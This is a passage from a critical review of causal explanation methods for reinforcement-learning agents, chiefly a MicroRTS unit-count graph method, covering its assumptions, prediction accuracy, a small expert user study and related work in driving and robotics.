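| 3 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

If the middle 95% of 1,000 such effects lie between 0.04 and 0.30, the program draws the arrow. If the effects of blue barracks on red workers lie between −0.08 and 0.11, it draws no arrow because the interval includes zero.

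The program makes two kinds of graph this way. A global graph uses all the recorded situations and shows only which arrows exist. A local graph uses the same fitted models for one situation and labels each arrow with the average effect in that situation. An effect that is positive in some situations and negative in others can disappear from the global graph, so the researchers suggest grouping similar situations and testing each group separately.

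In their main example, blue is building a barracks while red produces a "Heavy", a strong unit that can attack only adjacent cells. The local graph contains the chain

blue barracks → blue Ranged → red Heavy

in which the first arrow is positive and the second negative. In the steps that followed, the new barracks produced a Ranged unit, which destroyed a red Heavy. The researchers also simulated building more blue Heavies, and one of them destroyed a red Heavy too. These outcomes fit the graph, but they are weak tests because the rules allow both units to kill a Heavy. A stronger test would compare many matches with and without the extra unit.

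The graph also omits the most useful reason for choosing Ranged units, which is that they can attack from up to three cells away, while a Heavy has to be next to its target. Unit counts cannot represent this difference in range.

### When the arrows can be trusted

To interpret the effects as causal, Zhang and colleagues assume conditional ignorability, which means that once the listed variables are held fixed, nothing else influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. They regard this assumption as standard and satisfied. It is doubtful when the variables are only counts, because the positions of the armies affect both what the agent builds and which units die.

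The printed formulas also leave out something that the program does know. When it predicts the change in red Heavies, its inputs include every other count but not the current number of red Heavies. Here is an invented case in which blue's workers do all the killing and blue has the same number of workers throughout:

| Red Heavies now | Blue Ranged now | Average change in red Heavies |
|---|---|---|
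| 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blue builds Ranged units when it sees Heavies, and Heavies can die only if some are present. A model that omits the number of Heavies will therefore attribute their losses to the Ranged units. The original method's equation for supply depots similarly omitted the current number of depots.

The researchers' program controls for game time by including it when fitting the models, but the local graphs leave it out so that users don't misinterpret it. Game time had produced a false arrow in Build-Marine when Yu and colleagues relied on attention alone.

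Widening the interval from 90% to 95% removed five arrows from the global graph, including those from blue base to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavies. Both connections follow from the rules, because bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavies. The first arrow was probably lost because a player usually has one base, so the data contain little variation to learn from. A missing arrow is therefore no better evidence that a connection is absent here than it was in Build-Marine.

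Going from 95% to 99% removed three more arrows. Two of them formed a loop between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units, in which more of either goes with fewer new units of the other. The researchers use this loop in their local example to show a trade-off in the agent's production, so one of their main illustrations depends on some of the less certain arrows.

Unlike the original action influence models, this method allows such loops, because every arrow runs from a current count to a later change. The trade-off is plausible, since each unit costs two resources and the agent can't spend them twice. But the arrows describe this agent's play against one opponent, a program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. If the agent preferred other units or faced a different opponent, the same rules could produce a different graph. The researchers partly acknowledge this by calling the graph a surrogate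 of the policy's behaviour, not a model of its internal reasoning.

### Predicting actions and learning the graph quickly

Zhang and colleagues tested how well their local graphs predict an agent's actions in four environments, including PongDuel, a table-tennis game for two agents, and MicroRTS-Lite, a smaller version of MicroRTS. For this test, they added the agent's action to the graph as a variable. They also compared how long their method and PC took to learn the global graph. PC is an established algorithm that removes links between variables it finds to be independent.

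| Environment | Variables | Linear model (%) | Decision tree (%) | Causal graph (%) | PC (seconds) | Their method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 12.6 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 23.2 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 20.9 | 0.5 |

The causal graph predicts better than the decision tree in every environment except CartPole. Its lead is largest in MicroRTS-Lite, at 5.7 percentage points, but falls to 3.7 on the F1-score, which accounts for both missed actions and false predictions.

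The lead may not come from the graph. The method fits a BART model for each variable that has an arrow to the action, then averages their predictions, giving more weight to stronger arrows. BART combines many trees, which usually predict better together than one tree does. The right comparison would be with a BART model that uses all the variables and no graph.

The researchers wanted to show that the causes of an action alone contain enough information to predict it. These models can't show this because each also receives variables that the graph does not identify as causes. The researchers also removed all steps for which the local graph contained no cause of the action, without reporting how many there were, so the 86.0% applies to an unknown share of the steps.

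The speeds differ by a factor of about 42 in MicroRTS-Lite, but even the slower time, 20.9 seconds, is short compared with hours of training an agent. The difference would matter more with many variables because, in the worst case, the number of tests that PC needs grows much faster than the number of pairs. Yu and colleagues' program tests each pair only once, so the criticism that the number of tests grows too quickly doesn't apply to it. The paper doesn't report how long this program takes.

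The figure of 0.5 seconds is also surprisingly low. With 14 variables there are 182 ordered pairs, which leaves less than three milliseconds to fit each BART model, so the measurement may cover only part of the procedure. The researchers say that finding and displaying a graph of hundreds of variables remains difficult.

They did not run an action influence model in any of these environments, arguing that it explains something different. That is a fair reason for MicroRTS, where an arrow can combine many orders, but it is less convincing for CartPole and LunarLander, which have one agent and a few actions. Madumal and colleagues had already tested action influence models in both. The results therefore don't show that the new method explains single-agent behaviour better than action influence models do.

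### Eight experts and a question about Heavies

The human study had only eight participants, all graduate students with more than seven years' experience of strategy games, who took part by video call. They first watched a clip, wrote down the causal connections they saw and compared them with the global graph. Then they predicted what would happen after the next few steps in new situations.

Each participant made predictions under two conditions. In one, they saw the local graph but couldn't look at earlier moments of the match. In the other, they could look back and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a model's output, but had no graph. Participants answered all eight questions correctly with the graph and four of eight without it.

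The same people answered under both conditions, and nobody was wrong with the graph, so four people did better with it and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. The researchers say the study was too small for statistical conclusions and present it as exploratory.

The questions also closely resemble the graph. One asked how blue would counter red's plan to build Heavies, with answers such as "build a barracks, then more Ranged units". Someone can find much of the answer by following the negative arrows back from "red Heavy". This is useful to a teammate, but the questions test whether people can read the graph more than whether they understand the agent.

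Participants rated the local graphs between 4.38 and 4.63 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and sufficient detail. The global graphs scored lower, with 3.75 for sufficient detail. One expert wanted the global graphs to show whether each effect was positive or negative. The loop between Heavies and Ranged units also confused this expert until the experimenter explained it, and the expert then described it as "a tradeoff rather than a contradiction". Newcomers would probably need help too, since this expert had years of experience.

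### Asking "why not?" without action labels

Removing the labels makes it harder to connect the graph with a question about an action. If a spectator asks why the agent built barracks and not more workers, we can still compare the effect of an extra barracks with that of an extra worker, because each of these actions raises one count. Moving, attacking and harvesting have no counts of their own, so we can't use a graph of unit counts to answer "why didn't it attack?".

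Even for building, changing a count differs from taking the action, because the action also spends resources. In MicroRTS, a barracks costs five resources and a Ranged unit costs two. If an agent has five resources and one barracks, and we set the number of barracks to two while keeping everything else fixed, it still has five resources, enough for two Ranged units. If it builds the second barracks, it has no resources left. Changing only the count therefore makes barracks look better than they are. A method that simulates the action, as Yu and colleagues' does, can subtract the cost as long as resources are one of its variables.

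The version used for predicting actions avoids part of this problem because it includes the action as a variable. One could change the variables that influence the action until the predicted action changes, much as the distal-explanation program does with its decision tree. That would answer "why not B?" in terms of the agent's choices, but only for an agent that takes one action at a time.

A compromise for games with many units would be to add variables for orders, such as "number of workers told to harvest" or "number of units told to attack". This would make the graph larger, but a spectator's question would again correspond to a variable in it, and the program could compare the results of different orders.

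### Driving and robotics

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists path planning and manufacturing as areas where its results still need testing. Distal explanations would also suit driving, since people want to know why a car braked or changed lanes.

*Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024) notes that little research had examined the causality behind driving decisions made by deep learning. It says most methods for explaining reinforcement learning imitate the agent with a simpler model, such as a decision tree. That looks like an overstatement, because Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and listed 34 that imitate the policy, half of them with decision trees.

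The action influence papers have had some influence on vehicle research. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (2024) cites the original method, and *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) cites Yu and colleagues. Both deal with vehicles that interact, which again raises the problem of simultaneous actions. The gap between two cars can shrink because the front car brakes, the rear car accelerates, or both, so an arrow into "gap" can't be labelled with just one driver's action.

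In robotics, *causal action influence* is a measure of how much a robot's action can affect an object in its current situation. It differs from action influence models despite the similar name, and researchers use it to improve learning. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) calculates it by giving a learned model 64 random actions and comparing the predicted results, then uses it to help create additional training data. The influence is zero if the object ends up in the same place whatever the robot does. *CAIMAN* (2025) instead rewards a robot for reaching states where it can influence objects, so that it explores more usefully.

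Neither use explains a decision, but the idea could improve Yu and colleagues' explanations, whose arrows do not depend on the current state. *CAIMAN* uses local causal models, which remove any arrow that makes no difference in that state. With seven depots, such a model would drop the arrow from depots to barracks, because six or eight would also allow barracks. The influence measure alone would not be enough for explanations, because it covers only one simulation step and a depot takes many steps to affect the enemy.

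*Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2024) comes closer to explanation. The researchers trained a model to predict the effects of a simulated arm's actions, then used a form of SHAP to see how each part of an action contributed to the prediction. This gives information about the arm's surroundings, but it doesn't show why an agent would choose one movement over another. The arm's magnet rarely changed state between steps, so the data contained few examples of its effects, the same problem that arose with workers in Build-Marine.

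*CAG-WAM* (October 2026) includes the robot's candidate action in a structural causal model, again to help the robot choose an action rather than to explain its choice. The model deals with changes that have different sources. A robot may end up near an object because of its action, or because the situation was already developing that way. The current observation influences both the action and the changes that the action didn't cause, so a good outcome can follow an action that contributed nothing to it.

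Explanations of a StarCraft II agent have the same problem. If the enemy is already marching into a well-defended base, its losses will rise whether the agent builds a depot or does nothing, but the hand-drawn graph would still connect the depot with those losses.
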